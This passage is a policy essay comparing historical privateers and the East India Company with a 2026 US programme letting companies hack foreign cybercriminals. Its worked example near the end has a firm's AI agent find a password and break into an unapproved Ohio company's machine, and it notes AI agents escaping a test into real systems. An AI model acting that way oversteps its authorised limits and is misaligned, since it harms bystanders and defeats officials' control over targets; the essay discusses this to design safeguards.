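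If the judge condemned the prize, a federal marshal had to auction it within sixty days, under an amending Act of January 1813. Two per cent of the money went to a fund for the wounded and the families of the dead. The rest was divided as the owners and crew had agreed in writing or, if they had no written agreement, half to the owners and half to the crew. If the judge found the capture unlawful, he could order the crew to give everything back. If the crew had also lacked probable cause, he could award damages against the owners, the captain and the privateer itself.

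### What the privateers achieved

Kert counted at least 1,172 letters of marque, issued to just over 600 American ships. Estimates of captures are rougher. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Yes Privateers Mattered* (2014) gives at least 1,200 and perhaps 2,000, compared with about 250 for the US Navy, while Kert's yearly estimates add up to 1,470. Many crews never received prize money. The British recaptured some prizes, the captors burned or ransomed others, and Kert thinks perhaps one in three reached port.

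Historians disagree about how much this hurt Britain. Andrew Lambert, a British naval historian, says the privateers were "never significant", although he accepts that they took 7.5 per cent of the British merchant fleet. The Naval Institute's article replies that insurers were still charging wartime rates in September 1814, five months after Napoleon's abdication, and that losses among London and Liverpool merchants may have made Britain more willing to settle. Kert thinks that the privateers may have shortened the war but that the British blockade decided it at sea.

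The government also set limits on privateers' conduct but had little say in what they did, because the captains chose where to sail and went where they expected to find cargoes. If the government wanted anything else, it had to pay for it. Prisoners, for example, took up space and earned the crew nothing, so in August 1813 Congress began paying $25 for each one a privateer brought in. An agency that hired companies to disrupt criminal networks would face the same problem if it paid them only for attacking whatever they found most profitable.

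### One capture and one robbery in court

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *The Nereide* describes one capture by a privateer. In August 1813 Manuel Pinto, a merchant from Buenos Aires, chartered the British ship *Nereide* in London to carry goods home. Part of the cargo belonged to British owners and part to Pinto and other residents of Buenos Aires, who counted as subjects of neutral Spain. The ship had ten guns and sailed with a naval convoy but became separated from it. On 19 December the American privateer *Governor Tompkins* captured the ship near Madeira after a fight of about fifteen minutes.

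The captors took the *Nereide* to New York. Nobody claimed the ship or the British goods, so the district court condemned them. Pinto claimed the rest. The captors' lawyer argued that a neutral who hires an armed enemy ship and sails in it into a battle has given up his protection. He also pointed out that Pinto had first sworn he was the sole owner of goods he later said he shared with his father and sister. The court also condemned the goods Pinto had claimed.

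Pinto took the case to the Supreme Court, which reversed the decision in March 1815. It held that a neutral may ship goods in an armed enemy vessel as long as he does not help to arm it or to resist capture. A later report of the Supreme Court records that Pinto recovered everything he had asked for, apart from some goods that his lawyers had stopped claiming. The crew of the *Governor Tompkins*, who had fought for the cargo and brought it across the Atlantic, earned nothing from Pinto's part of it.

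Pinto's success was unusual. Kert notes that the procedure tended to favour captors and that few owners appealed. But a foreigner with no political influence could still recover his property in the captors' own courts, because captors had to go to court before they could be paid.

That pressure did not apply when a crew stole things small enough to carry away. In November 1814 men from the privateer *Scourge* boarded a neutral Haitian schooner, the *Amiable Nancy*. One of their officers confirmed in ten minutes that its papers were in order, but the men plundered the schooner for two hours and took the papers with them. A British warship seized it a few days later because it had no papers. The case reached a judge only because the victims travelled to New York and sued.

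In the U.S. Supreme Court's *The Amiable Nancy* (1818), Justice Joseph Story called the robbery a "gross and wanton outrage". But he held that the owners of the *Scourge*, who had not ordered it, owed compensation for actual losses but no punitive damages. He reasoned that the government had chosen to use privateers knowing that some would misbehave, and that courts should not defeat that policy by making the service too costly. The Court also refused compensation for the voyage's lost profits. A lower court had already cut the award from more than $10,700 to about $2,900 plus some legal costs. Story's reasoning favoured the government's policy over the interests of bystanders, who had no part in choosing it.

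Others used the prize court to launder goods. In one case a two-ton open boat, the *Lark*, arrived in Portland on the deck of its 140-ton "prize". The local customs collector suspected the two crews had arranged the capture to bring in British goods, but he could only recommend that the government revoke the licence. In January 1814 Secretary of State James Monroe stopped collectors from giving letters to vessels with fewer than 20 men, which excluded most boats of this kind. A judge who saw only the papers and the sailors' answers could easily miss a fraud if both crews told the same story.

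### Why states gave up privateering

Privateers caused quarrels with neutral countries. In 1758 Britain encouraged its privateers to attack neutral ships carrying French colonial goods, most of them Dutch. So many small vessels joined in that the insurers at Lloyd's complained, and the government set a minimum size for privateers. In 1780 Catherine II of Russia declared that neutral ships could trade with countries at war, and other neutral states joined her in defending that right, by force if necessary.

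Navies were a second reason. They needed the same sailors as privateers, and governments limited how many professional seamen a privateer could hire. A navy could also blockade a port, which a crew paid in shares of captured cargo could not do. Kert adds that merchant ships could no longer compete with warships once warships had steam engines, iron hulls and heavier guns.

Peace left armed crews without lawful work, so some joined the navy and others became pirates. When English-speaking pirates attacked shipping in India, the Mughal ruler turned to the East India Company for protection, although the Company had not sent the pirates. The Company then demanded help from the Royal Navy.

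Privateering was formally abolished in 1856, when the powers met in Paris to settle the Crimean War. France wanted a permanent rule that enemy goods, apart from contraband, were safe on neutral ships. Britain had accepted the rule for that war only, and wanted an end to privateering in return for keeping it. Britain had the world's largest merchant fleet to protect, and the United States could turn its own large merchant fleet into privateers. The Declaration of Paris adopted both measures. Most other states joined gladly, since the strongest naval power had at last agreed to protect neutral trade. They also closed their ports to privateers, so a captain would have had to take every prize home.

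The United States refused to sign the 1856 Declaration of Paris, which abolished privateering. The naval historian Michael J. Crawford explains that the United States would give up privateering only if navies also stopped seizing private property at sea. Because its navy was small, it had reason to think the declaration favoured countries with large ones.

In *The Rise, Fall, and Rise Again of Privateers*, the economist Alexander Tabarrok argues instead that privateering fell into disuse after the US federal government made privateers' performance hard to monitor. This explanation blames bad administration rather than private force itself. It may explain part of the American decline, but it cannot explain why Britain and France had not used privateers since the Napoleonic Wars.

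Janice Thomson, a political scientist, gives the broadest account in *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994), on which Egloff relies. States let private parties use violence overseas because their own forces were too weak or too constrained to win the wealth and power they wanted, and because rulers could then deny responsibility. The Hudson Institute's *Here Come the Cyber Privateers* describes how Elizabeth I's order forbidding Francis Drake's raid on Cadiz arrived only after he had sailed. But rulers often could not stop the violence they had started. Over time, states came to hold each other responsible for violence that began on their territory, so governments needed either to control private captains or to outlaw them.

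A British yard built the *Alabama* for the Confederacy, which used it to raid Union merchant ships during the American Civil War. In 1872 an international tribunal ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million for the damage done by the *Alabama* and similar ships. The Center for Maritime Strategy points out that the British government, rather than the shipbuilders, paid.

Thomson gives the best explanation of why governments wanted control, but her account does not explain why they agreed in 1856 rather than fifty years earlier. The bargain in Paris explains the timing. Britain gave up privateering, which it no longer needed and its rivals might use, and got something in return. Egloff infers that an agreement on commercial cyber-espionage would probably need a similar political deal. The same is likely true of state-commissioned hacking, since no country with skilled private hackers will give them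 up without getting something in return.

### The East India Company and its five Acts

A letter of marque covered one ship for a few months, whereas the East India Company held its powers for generations. Elizabeth I gave the Company, a group of London merchants, a monopoly on English trade with Asia in 1600, and a charter from Charles II in 1661 allowed it to make war and peace with non-Christian rulers. In 1686 it attacked the Mughal Empire, lost, and had to pay an indemnity. It won the Battle of Plassey in 1757, and eight years later the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the taxes of Bengal. The Company was soon governing millions of people while answering to its shareholders in London.

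Parliament intervened in 1773. The Company had kept collecting taxes through a famine that killed a large part of Bengal's population, and it was now close to bankruptcy and needed a government loan. The Regulating Act created a royal court of law in Calcutta and a governor-general with a council of four. It required the directors to show ministers their correspondence about government and war. The Company's governments in Bombay and Madras now needed Bengal's consent to start a war, except in an emergency.

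The Act kept ministers informed, but it did not let them change the orders they read. In Calcutta, three hostile councillors repeatedly outvoted the governor-general, Warren Hastings. In 1775 Bombay went to war with the Marathas, a powerful Indian confederacy, without Bengal's consent.

Pitt's India Act of 1784 gave ministers, through a new Board of Control, the power to read the Company's papers on government, war and revenue and to rewrite the directors' orders. The Act also declared conquest in India contrary to the wishes of the British nation, and it barred the governor-general from starting a war without authority from London unless an enemy had attacked or was preparing to. A letter could take six months to reach Calcutta, so in practice the governor-general decided whether an enemy was preparing to attack. Lord Wellesley, who took the post in 1798, conquered Mysore and fought the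 Marathas before London recalled him in 1805, and the Company kept most of the territory he had taken.

The next two Acts separated the Company's trade from its government of India. The Charter Act of 1813 ended its monopoly of trade with India but kept its monopolies of tea and the China trade. It also asserted the Crown's sovereignty over the Company's territories and made the Company keep separate accounts for commerce and government. In 1833 Parliament ended the Company's trading and left it to govern India on the Crown's behalf. The Company could no longer use its political power to favour its own trade, but Indian taxpayers still had to pay its shareholders a fixed dividend of 10.5 per cent.

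The Company's own Indian soldiers began the rebellion of 1857. The Government of India Act of 1858 then ended the Company's rule, transferring its territories and army to the Crown and putting a minister who answered to Parliament in charge. None of the five Acts gave the people of India any power to remove their rulers.

The state was slow to control the Company partly because the Company was useful. From 1767 it paid the Treasury £400,000 a year, and many members of Parliament owned its stock. Because India was so far away, ministers depended on reports from the people they were meant to supervise. The state also had no administrators of its own in India who could have taken over.

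There was also a respectable argument for delay. In 1783 Charles James Fox proposed a bill to put the Company under commissioners chosen by Parliament. Opponents objected that Fox and his allies could use the Company's many well-paid posts to buy votes in the House of Commons. The House of Lords rejected the bill, under pressure from the king. The objection was partly self-interested, but the danger was real, since taking power from a company can leave a government with too much power. Pitt's Act passed the next year partly because it left most appointments with the directors.

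Parliament usually acted when the Company needed something from it. In 1773 the Company needed a loan, and in 1813 and 1833 its charter was due for renewal. Between those dates, it could keep using powers that Parliament would probably not have granted again.

### Testing the comparison with AI

Egloff wrote about hackers and computer networks in 2015, before companies had AI agents that could carry out long intrusions by themselves. He compares hackers who serve a state's interests to privateers and, more loosely, large technology companies to the trading companies. He warns that a misleading analogy can lead to disastrous policy, so the differences need as much attention as the similarities.

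A privateer was fairly easy to identify by the time it took a prize. It often approached under a false flag, but it raised its own before fighting, and its captain left a copy of the commission aboard each ship he captured. When a licensed firm attacks a data centre abroad, the owner may learn only that some machines have stopped working. Egloff describes two problems of attribution, tracing an attack to a group and tying the group to a state, and he thinks the second is much harder. He also notes that privateers risked their lives if an attack failed, while hackers often sit safely in their own country. An AI agent reduces the risk further, because the firm does not need a person at the keyboard. A state that issues a commission should therefore keep a record linking the firm to every machine it enters, and set up an office where foreign owners can complain. Otherwise, the people the firm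 harms cannot claim on its bond.

Prizes are harder to replace. A court could hold a ship until it had decided who owned it, and a captor who lost the case had to give it back. If the security firm copies the gang's files, it can hand them to a court and still have them. If it only switches off the server, there is nothing to sell. Lynch, in an essay for Aspen Digital, also argues that the internet offers few prizes to seize. Stolen cryptocurrency is a partial exception, because a court can take control of it and return it to the victims. But a firm that earned its income from seized cryptocurrency would go after rich gangs and ignore those that attack hospitals for political reasons. Hardy (2026), in *Missed the Marque*, notes that the presidential memorandum of August 2026 allows for a bond of at least $1 million but offers companies no apparent financial incentive, while a bill in Congress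 to revive letters of marque would let them share the profits.

The prize court was an incomplete check on privateers. It reviewed the captures that crews wanted to sell, but not routinely the ships they burned at sea or the clothes and money that the men of the *Scourge* carried off. A secret operation that only disables a machine is much more like these cases than like the capture of the *Nereide*, because the firm has no reason to bring it before a court.

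An agency could still tie payment to judgment by holding back most of the firm's fee until a judge or an independent panel had examined the logs and found that the firm stayed within its commission. The panel would have to see every operation, including failures. It would need a lawyer to argue for the absent owner, who, unlike Pinto, will not appear. It would also need technical staff, since a firm could alter its logs, much as the *Lark*'s crew may have prepared their story. This would be weaker than a public court with a foreign claimant present, but it would give the firm a financial reason to keep good evidence.

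*A Case for Cyber Privateering*, from the Irregular Warfare Initiative, argues more optimistically that digital privateers would pose less risk to bystanders than the old ones did, because the United States could set up systems to limit the damage. Technical limits would help, and they could be stricter than any a government could impose on a captain at sea. But an AI agent, unlike a captured ship, could copy itself many times, and AI agents have already broken out of a test and into real companies' systems. A state would need proof that the limits work on the particular model the firm intends to use.

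The narrow scope of a letter of marque would also suit AI operations. Each letter named one ship and one captain and expired within months, and customs officers checked the ship's guns against it before the ship could leave again. A commission for an AI operation could name the exact version of the model, the tools it may use, the permitted targets and the official in charge, and it could lapse if any of these changed. A model would be harder to inspect than a ship's guns, but the firm could at least be required to prove which version it ran.

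The comparison between technology companies and the East India Company is looser, as Egloff accepts. He notes that Google asked the State Department and the National Security Agency for help after alleged Chinese intrusions in 2009 and 2010, much as the Company had called on the Royal Navy. But modern companies sell to many governments and are less attached to their home state. An AI developer also has no charter to make war and does not tax or govern anyone, so the Company's history is of little use in predicting how one will behave.

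Parliament gave the East India Company powers without a good way to see how the Company was using them, came to rely on the income, and then had to wait for a bankruptcy or a renewal date before it could change the terms. A government can fall into the same position with a company that supplies its main tool for cyber operations, even if the company never wanted political power. If each commission expires after a few months, officials can regularly refuse to renew it or tighten its terms, but only if they have another way to get the work done.

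## Authorising companies to carry out cyber operations

On 12 August 2026 President Trump told the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to set up a programme in which American companies would break into foreign criminals' computers on the government's behalf. Under this programme, the security firm could apply to disable the gang's server. The firm would work under a government contract instead of a letter of marque, and officials would judge the operation before it began, whereas a prize court judged a capture afterwards.

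### What the memorandum requires

Trump's order *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026) puts the National Coordination Center in charge. Trump created the Center in January 2025 through an order on immigration enforcement. The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security each appoint an executive director, and the two directors approve operations.

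A company needs a contract with one of the two departments and must pass vetting of its technical skill, premises, staff and "proven performance of cyber operations". The last requirement may favour firms that have already hacked for the government, since few others could lawfully have gained experience against unwilling targets. Officials must keep the programme open to smaller companies.

The memorandum lets the departments decide whether to require a bond of at least $1 million, although KERA News' *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (2026) describes the bond as a fixed condition of joining. A company forfeits the bond if it does not comply with its contract, but Hardy notes that the memorandum does not define "non-compliance".

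Participating companies may sign separate commercial agreements with private businesses and with federal, state and local agencies. A business can pass on what it has learned about its attackers, which the company can use to propose an operation. The security firm's client, or any other victim with a firm on contract, could start the process this way, which may give wealthy victims more influence over whom the government pursues. Companies have to disclose these agreements to the Center, so officials can at least check whose attackers keep appearing in the proposals.

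The programme covers two kinds of work. In a Cyber Surveillance Operation, the company enters a system without the owner's permission and collects information while trying to stay undetected. A Cyber Effects Operation manipulates, disrupts or destroys systems or data. Copying the gang's messages would be surveillance, and shutting down the server would be an effects operation. The two overlap slightly, because surveillance may include temporary disruption that is not meant to affect whether the equipment can be used.

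The directors must review every package (a proposed operation and its supporting documents) and give the company written approval and direction before it acts. It is unclear whether both directors have to agree, because one clause requires only "coordination" between them, while another refers to them approving each package together. The difference would matter if DHS wanted to shut down a server that Justice wanted to leave running.

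The directors may not approve an operation with Critical Outcomes, meaning one that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or armed attack under international law. *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's summary of its expert panel, describes such operations as unauthorised. The memorandum itself only limits the directors' power and does not rule out approval by someone above them. The word "likely" could also allow an operation with, say, a one-in-five chance of injuring a patient. Financial ruin for the owner of a data centre would not count as a Critical Outcome.

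If a company discovers that an operation has gone beyond its approved limits, for instance by reaching an American or a computer in the United States, it must stop. It must then carry out minimisation, which limits how much of the information it should not have it can keep and share, and immediately notify the Center, which tells the Justice Department. If a company comes to believe that an approved operation may have Critical Outcomes, a separate clause requires it to notify the Center but does not mention stopping. The directors could easily add a requirement to stop to the programme's procedures, and they should, because a company has a stronger reason to stop when it expects someone to die than when it has reached the wrong server.

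The Center must evaluate each company at least once a year. The directors must report on the programme within 180 days, by 8 February 2027, and every year after that. Their report goes to the president's homeland security adviser and the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. The memorandum does not require a report to Congress or the public. A classified annex governs the workflow and the method for deciding whether a target is eligible, so outsiders cannot learn how officials make that decision.

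### When a gang may belong to a state

The programme may target only foreign groups that commit cyber-enabled crime against the United States, its people or its interests. It may not target a group that is an institutional part of a foreign government or wholly directed by one. Officials must assume that a group has no such connection unless "clear intelligence" establishes it.

The memorandum permits action against a gang that does occasional jobs for a security service and robs hospitals the rest of the time, because the gang is not wholly under the state's direction. This holds even if American officials know about the connection. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, by Nikita Shah and Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, therefore overstates the exclusion when it says that the memorandum forbids action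 against state-associated groups.

Shah and Harding also give the best reason for the presumption. Some Russian gangs overlap with state hackers, North Korean state hackers steal money, and some Chinese hackers commit crimes on the side. Working out who controls a group could take months, by which time the chance to act may have passed. Without a presumption, a gang could protect itself by encouraging rumours that it had government connections.

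However, the presumption treats a lack of evidence that a group is state-run as evidence that it is not. Suppose that 20 of 100 groups are state-run and that American agencies have clear intelligence about 12 of those 20. The presumption would make the other 88 groups eligible, including eight that are state-run. One in 11 eligible targets would then be a government body, even if every official had followed the rule correctly. The real proportions are unknown, but the error is larger where American intelligence is weaker.

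If officials get this wrong, an American company will have attacked a foreign state on Washington's written instructions, and that state could reasonably hold Washington responsible. It might retaliate against the company or uninvolved American businesses. Mondaq's *Private Sector Hackers* warns that even operations against criminals could escalate the campaigns that hostile states run with those criminals.

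The presumption is easier to defend for surveillance than for destruction, because surveillance can reveal who runs the group before anyone damages its systems. Officials could require positive evidence that a group is criminal before approving an effects operation. The memorandum's test is whether clear intelligence exists, but its public text does not specify how hard anyone must search for it. For both kinds of operation, officials could make the intelligence agencies record where they looked.

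### The law-enforcement exception

A presidential memorandum cannot make a crime lawful. ComplexDiscovery points out that the definition of surveillance uses the same terms as the offence in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, namely access without authorisation or beyond it. The programme therefore depends on section 1030(f) of the Act, which exempts "lawfully authorized" investigative, protective or intelligence activity of a law-enforcement agency. The memorandum uses similar language, describing the companies' work as part of "investigatory, protective, or intelligence operations" by federal law enforcement.

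To rely on this exception, a company would have to show that its intrusion was the agency's activity. It could reasonably argue that agencies can act only through people, so if an official chose the server, approved the method and could stop the work, it seems artificial to treat the intrusion as the company's own project. But section 1030(f) mentions agencies and not their contractors. Congress could have written a broader exception, as it did in parts of the federal wiretap law, which cover any "person acting under color of law".

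The company would also have to show that the activity was lawfully authorised. The exception removes one prohibition but gives an agency no new power, so the agency has to find its authority elsewhere. Taterka wrote in *Prosecuting the CIA* (2016) that no court had interpreted the exception or decided what "lawfully authorized" means. Cooper and Chertoff noted that the question is still unresolved for private companies. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told the IST panel that the memorandum creates no new authority and cannot override the Act or the surveillance statutes.

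American offensive cyber operations usually rely on military powers under Title 10 of the United States Code or intelligence powers under Title 50. CSIS explains that the FBI and the DHS intelligence office have Title 50 powers but not Title 10 powers. An effects operation that looked more like a military attack than an investigation would therefore be hard to justify under this programme, even if it killed nobody.

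According to Bailey, companies are protected only if they follow the government's directions without exercising discretion. This is hard to reconcile with the programme's purpose, because the memorandum praises the "ingenuity of the private sector". A firm that improvises may achieve more, but it also makes the operation look less like the agency's. An AI agent that chooses which machine to target next makes this problem worse.

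Bailey also warned that companies could lose some of their existing powers by joining. Certain laws let communications providers act to protect their own networks, and a provider may lose that legal protection when it acts as the government's proxy. A large cloud company might reasonably decide that it can do more against criminals by staying out.

### Hack-back and letters of marque in Congress

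Members of Congress have proposed giving private parties more independence. Representative Tom Graves introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019. It would have given victims of hacking a defence against prosecution if they entered an attacker's computer to identify the attacker, disrupt the attack or monitor the attacker. The bill required victims to notify the FBI first but not to get its approval. The defence did not cover victims who intentionally destroyed other people's data on someone else's computer, and it did not block civil suits. Congress never passed the bill.

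The bill would have allowed hacking back, in which the victim decides whom to pursue. Under the August memorandum, a victim can only help prepare a proposal. The difference matters most when a gang attacks through a hijacked computer, because a victim who hacks back might break into another victim's computer.

Representative David Schweikert's Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025 is much broader. It would let the president commission private parties to seize people and property abroad that he determined belonged to a criminal enterprise behind cybercrime. The commission could extend to a foreign government's property and would not be limited to computers. The bill requires a bond but lets the president set the amount.

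Senator Mike Lee introduced the Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act in July 2026, with a companion bill from Representative Tim Burchett in the House. Lee proposed that participants split their profits with the federal government. Hardy writes that the bill was making no progress when Trump issued his memorandum four weeks later. The memorandum does not mention letters of marque, prizes or Congress's constitutional power to grant them.

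A letter of marque under an Act of Congress would have a firmer legal basis than a contested exception, and a later president could not cancel the whole scheme alone. But letting companies share the profits would bring back the privateers' preference for rich targets. Congress could remove most of the legal doubt more simply with a short amendment extending section 1030(f) to contractors for operations that an official had approved in writing, without letting companies choose targets or keep what they seize.

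### Capacity, mistakes and incentives

Supporters argue that the government has too few people to deal with the amount of crime. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) puts consumers' reported losses in 2025 at more than $20.8 billion. *Trump's Cyber Privateers* (2026), a Townhall opinion column in favour of the programme, puts the increase from the year before at 26 per cent.

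Uren (2026), in *Trump's Private Hacker Memo Is the Right Idea*, calls the plan "unexpectedly measured". According to Hardy's summary, Uren argues that the FBI can pursue only the highest-priority groups and that the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command have other priorities, so companies could plausibly take on the gangs that nobody is pursuing. Wilson and Uren, in *Trump's private hacker memo is the right idea*, add that traditional law enforcement has not worked against these criminals and that the government has turned to disrupting them instead. Shah and Harding think companies could add speed and scale against ransomware gangs, high-volume fraud and scam compounds in Asia.

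The loss figures show that the problem is large, but not how much of it more hacking would prevent, since a gang that loses a server can rent another. Earlier disruptions that judges approved are better evidence. In 2020 a Virginia court allowed a technology company to disrupt TrickBot, a network of hijacked computers that criminals rented for attacks. Mondaq reports that the takedown, in which Cyber Command also took part, eliminated 94 per cent of TrickBot's servers. In January 2026 Google took down a proxy network that hackers were using, also with a court's approval.

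These cases show that companies can do useful work, but they weaken the argument for the new programme, because a judge reviewed the plans and the companies did not need the August memorandum. Mondaq argues, however, that courts probably lack the speed and technical knowledge to approve many such operations. That may be true when a server is about to move, but the argument is less persuasive when investigators have watched a network for months.

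Critics doubt that companies can reliably identify the right target. Jason Kikta, a former Cyber Command official, told the IST panel it was "farcical" to think that private companies would attribute attacks better than the NSA. Nick Carr, who ran Microsoft's intelligence team on cybercrime and ransomware for almost four years, has a less sweeping objection. *President Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026) quotes him on "how few organizations can repeatably do it right", and he includes some government agencies among those that cannot. Officials can correct a company's mistake only if they have better evidence than the company does, so their approval adds little if they rely mainly on the company's own report.

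A correctly identified server may still hold other people's data. According to the Townhall column, the security expert Chris Wysopal has warned that attacking a scammer's data centre could knock a hospital offline. Lynch's objection about hitting the wrong system applies here too. Even if an official checks what else runs on the machine, its contents can change between the approval and the attack.

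Escalation is harder to assess. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* reports that China revised its National Defence Mobilisation Law for the first time since 2010, 16 days after Trump signed the memorandum. The law covers the mobilisation of civilians and civilian resources, and the article warns that China might apply the idea of a "people's war" to cyberspace. Governments usually need much longer than 16 days to prepare such a law, so the timing does not show that China was responding to the memorandum. Still, if both countries give civilian companies a larger role in cyber operations, each will find it harder to treat the other's companies as bystanders.

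Another risk is that capable companies will not join. Hardy expects the programme to struggle to attract talent, since companies would take on serious legal and operational risk for no clear reward. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* (2026) adds that a criminal trial could force a company to reveal its tools and staff. Shah and Harding report that companies also fear cartels might take revenge on their employees. The administration counts Mexican cartels among the transnational criminal organisations it wants to fight.

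If these risks deter cautious companies, the programme may be left with firms that worry less about the consequences or badly need the work. Jen Ellis, another member of the IST panel, suggested that large companies might subcontract to smaller ones, though it is unclear whether the programme would allow this. Paying well could attract better firms, but Kikta has warned against paying per operation. A firm paid this way earns more by taking down ten easy servers than by spending a month on a difficult one.

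Shah and Harding recommend a pilot, such as one in which companies seize criminals' cryptocurrency wallets. This is a sensible first test because officials can return money taken from the wrong person, but they cannot undo the disruption if an operation takes a hospital offline. But a pilot limited to wallets would not show whether companies can safely disable servers, so officials would need separate evidence before allowing that.

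### The gang's server, from proposal to shutdown

Suppose the security firm wants to use an AI agent to shut down the gang's server, and the agent's developer has agreed to this use. The details below are invented, but the steps follow the memorandum.

1. **Joining.** The firm passes vetting, signs a contract with the Justice Department and posts a bond. It discloses its agreement with the client.
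2. **Proposal.** The client's logs lead to a rented machine in a foreign data centre. The firm fills in the official template, proposing to delete the software that the gang uses to run its attacks. It reports that the machine also hosts forty other customers' websites.
3. **Eligibility.** Officials ask the intelligence agencies whether a state runs the gang. One report claims that a member used to work for the local security service. This is not clear intelligence of state control, so the gang remains eligible.
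4. **Deconfliction.** Officials check whether the plan would disrupt another agency's work. The FBI is collecting evidence from the same machine for an indictment and asks for two weeks. The directors give it nine days, accepting that the gang may move in the meantime.
5. **Legal review.** Justice Department lawyers check whether the operation affects Americans or needs a court's permission. Nothing in the package suggests that it does.
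6. **Critical Outcomes.** One of the forty websites takes appointments for a clinic. The clinic also takes bookings by telephone, so the directors think serious injury unlikely, but they forbid the firm to switch off the whole machine.
7. **Approval.** The directors approve in writing one action on one machine, with a named version of the model, during six hours at night.
8. **Operation.** After two hours, the agent discovers that the gang's software takes orders from a second machine, and it finds the password. The firm had told it to stop the attacks, so it logs in and starts copying files. The second machine belongs to a small company in Ohio, and the gang had hijacked it.

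An analyst notices the American address 11 minutes later. The firm must now stop the operation, carry out minimisation and notify the Center. But the memorandum's duty begins when the company "discovers" the problem, and the agent's log had contained the address from the start. A firm could delay discovery by having fewer people read the logs. The procedures should therefore make the duty begin when the information reaches the firm's systems, and require an automatic alert.

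The approved plan should also include a safe way to withdraw. If the analyst simply cuts the connection, the firm may leave its own tools on the gang's server, where the gang can find and reuse them. Minimisation is difficult too, because deleting the copied files would protect the Ohio company's privacy but destroy evidence of what the agent did. The firm could instead seal the files and give the Justice Department control of them.

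The legal risk is greatest for those 11 minutes. The directors approved one foreign machine, so the firm can hardly argue that they authorised the entry in Ohio. The government would ordinarily need a warrant or the owner's consent to search that computer. The memorandum requires the firm to tell the Center, and the Center to tell the Justice Department, but requires no one to tell the Ohio company.

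Everyone in this example followed the steps, but nobody asked what the agent would do if it found a password for another machine. The directors could have required a network filter, outside the agent's control, that blocked every address except the approved one. The gang's second machine would then have stayed online until the Justice Department obtained a warrant or the owner's help. That delay is acceptable because the filter keeps the choice of targets with officials.

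### How many operations officials can review

If companies submit 40 packages a day and each takes three hours to review, the programme would need 120 hours of review a day. That is 15 full-time reviewers working eight-hour days, with no allowance for leave, training or meetings. If Justice and DHS each reviewed every package separately, they would need 30 reviewers between them.

The directors cannot delegate the whole task, because the memorandum requires them to review every package themselves. A director spending eight hours on nothing else would have 12 minutes for each of the 40 packages. That might be enough to check a well-prepared summary, but not to notice that one of the forty websites belongs to a clinic.

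These volumes are hypothetical, and the programme may start with only a few packages a month. But AI agents could increase the number quickly by making it easier to find targets and write proposals. Reviewing them does not get easier at the same rate, and a government that lacks the staff to pursue gangs may also lack the staff to supervise companies that do.

The memorandum tells the Center to use automation where appropriate. Software could check that a form is complete or that an address has not changed since the proposal. Letting a model write the only summary that a director reads would be riskier, because the director would then see only the facts the model included. A safer approach is to limit packages to the number that staff can properly review, and to put the most dangerous gangs first.

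Nick Leiserson of IST identified a related conflict between speed and deconfliction. Companies may move faster than the government, but then they are more likely to disrupt an investigation or an intelligence operation. Checking with every agency prevents this but uses up the time the companies were supposed to save. Shah and Harding recommend clearing a list of targets with the other agencies in advance, which could let officials approve some routine operations faster. The list would help with gangs that investigators already know, but not with a new gang that has just attacked a hospital.

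### Where the programme stands

The directors had 60 days, until 11 October 2026, to establish the operating procedures, and they may not approve any operation that does not comply with them. On 15 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was still laying the groundwork and that payment and protection for companies remained unresolved. Neither department appears to have announced finished procedures since then.

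The directors' first report will go to the National Cyber Director's office. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, was due to lead that office temporarily while Kirsten Davies sought Senate confirmation, according to *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If he still holds both posts when the report arrives in February, he will also be leading intelligence agencies whose own operations the companies might disrupt. He would have a strong reason to insist on deconfliction, but he would not be an independent judge of whether the programme had served the public well.

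MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* reports that the White House announced on 25 November that it would move its cyber policy and operations teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council. The National Cyber Director's office will join the new structure, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*. The Homeland Security Council is supposed to help write the programme's procedures. The office that reviews the programme could therefore work closely with the people who wrote its rules, and Congress would have to ask for the report itself if it wanted an outside judgement.

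## Writing a contract that governs the contractor's conduct

The security firm's contract under the August programme can name the server that the firm may disable, but it cannot list every precaution the firm should take to protect the forty other websites on that server. Economists call a contract with such gaps incomplete. The gaps do the most damage when taking the unlisted precautions would cost the contractor money.

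### What a contractor does with the gaps

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) compares a service that a government runs itself with one that it buys from a private contractor. Whoever runs the service can put effort e into cutting its cost, which saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). The contract does not specify that part of quality, so the contractor can lower it without breaching the contract.

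In the server operation, quality includes care for bystanders. The firm might find a way to do without the analyst who would spend two days finding out what else runs on the machine. This would save her pay but lower quality by putting the other websites at greater risk.

Cost-cutting effort e is worth c(e) − b(e) − e to everyone combined, where c(e) is the saving and b(e) is the harm. This value is greatest where c′(e) − b′(e) = 1, meaning that one more unit of effort saves exactly one unit after subtracting the harm. The contractor keeps the saving and bears none of the harm, so it ignores b(e) and keeps cutting costs until c′(e) = 1.

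Suppose that c = 4√e and b = 3√e, so every cut does harm worth three-quarters of what it saves.

| Who chooses the effort | Effort e | Saving c | Harm b | Net value c − b − e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts everyone's interests | 0.25 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Private contractor | 4 | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| Public employee who is hard to replace | 0.0625 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |

The contractor makes a profit of 4 from its effort while bystanders lose 6. (The original theory assumes that harm does not slow down as effort grows. This example drops that assumption to keep the numbers simple, but each condition still has only one solution.)

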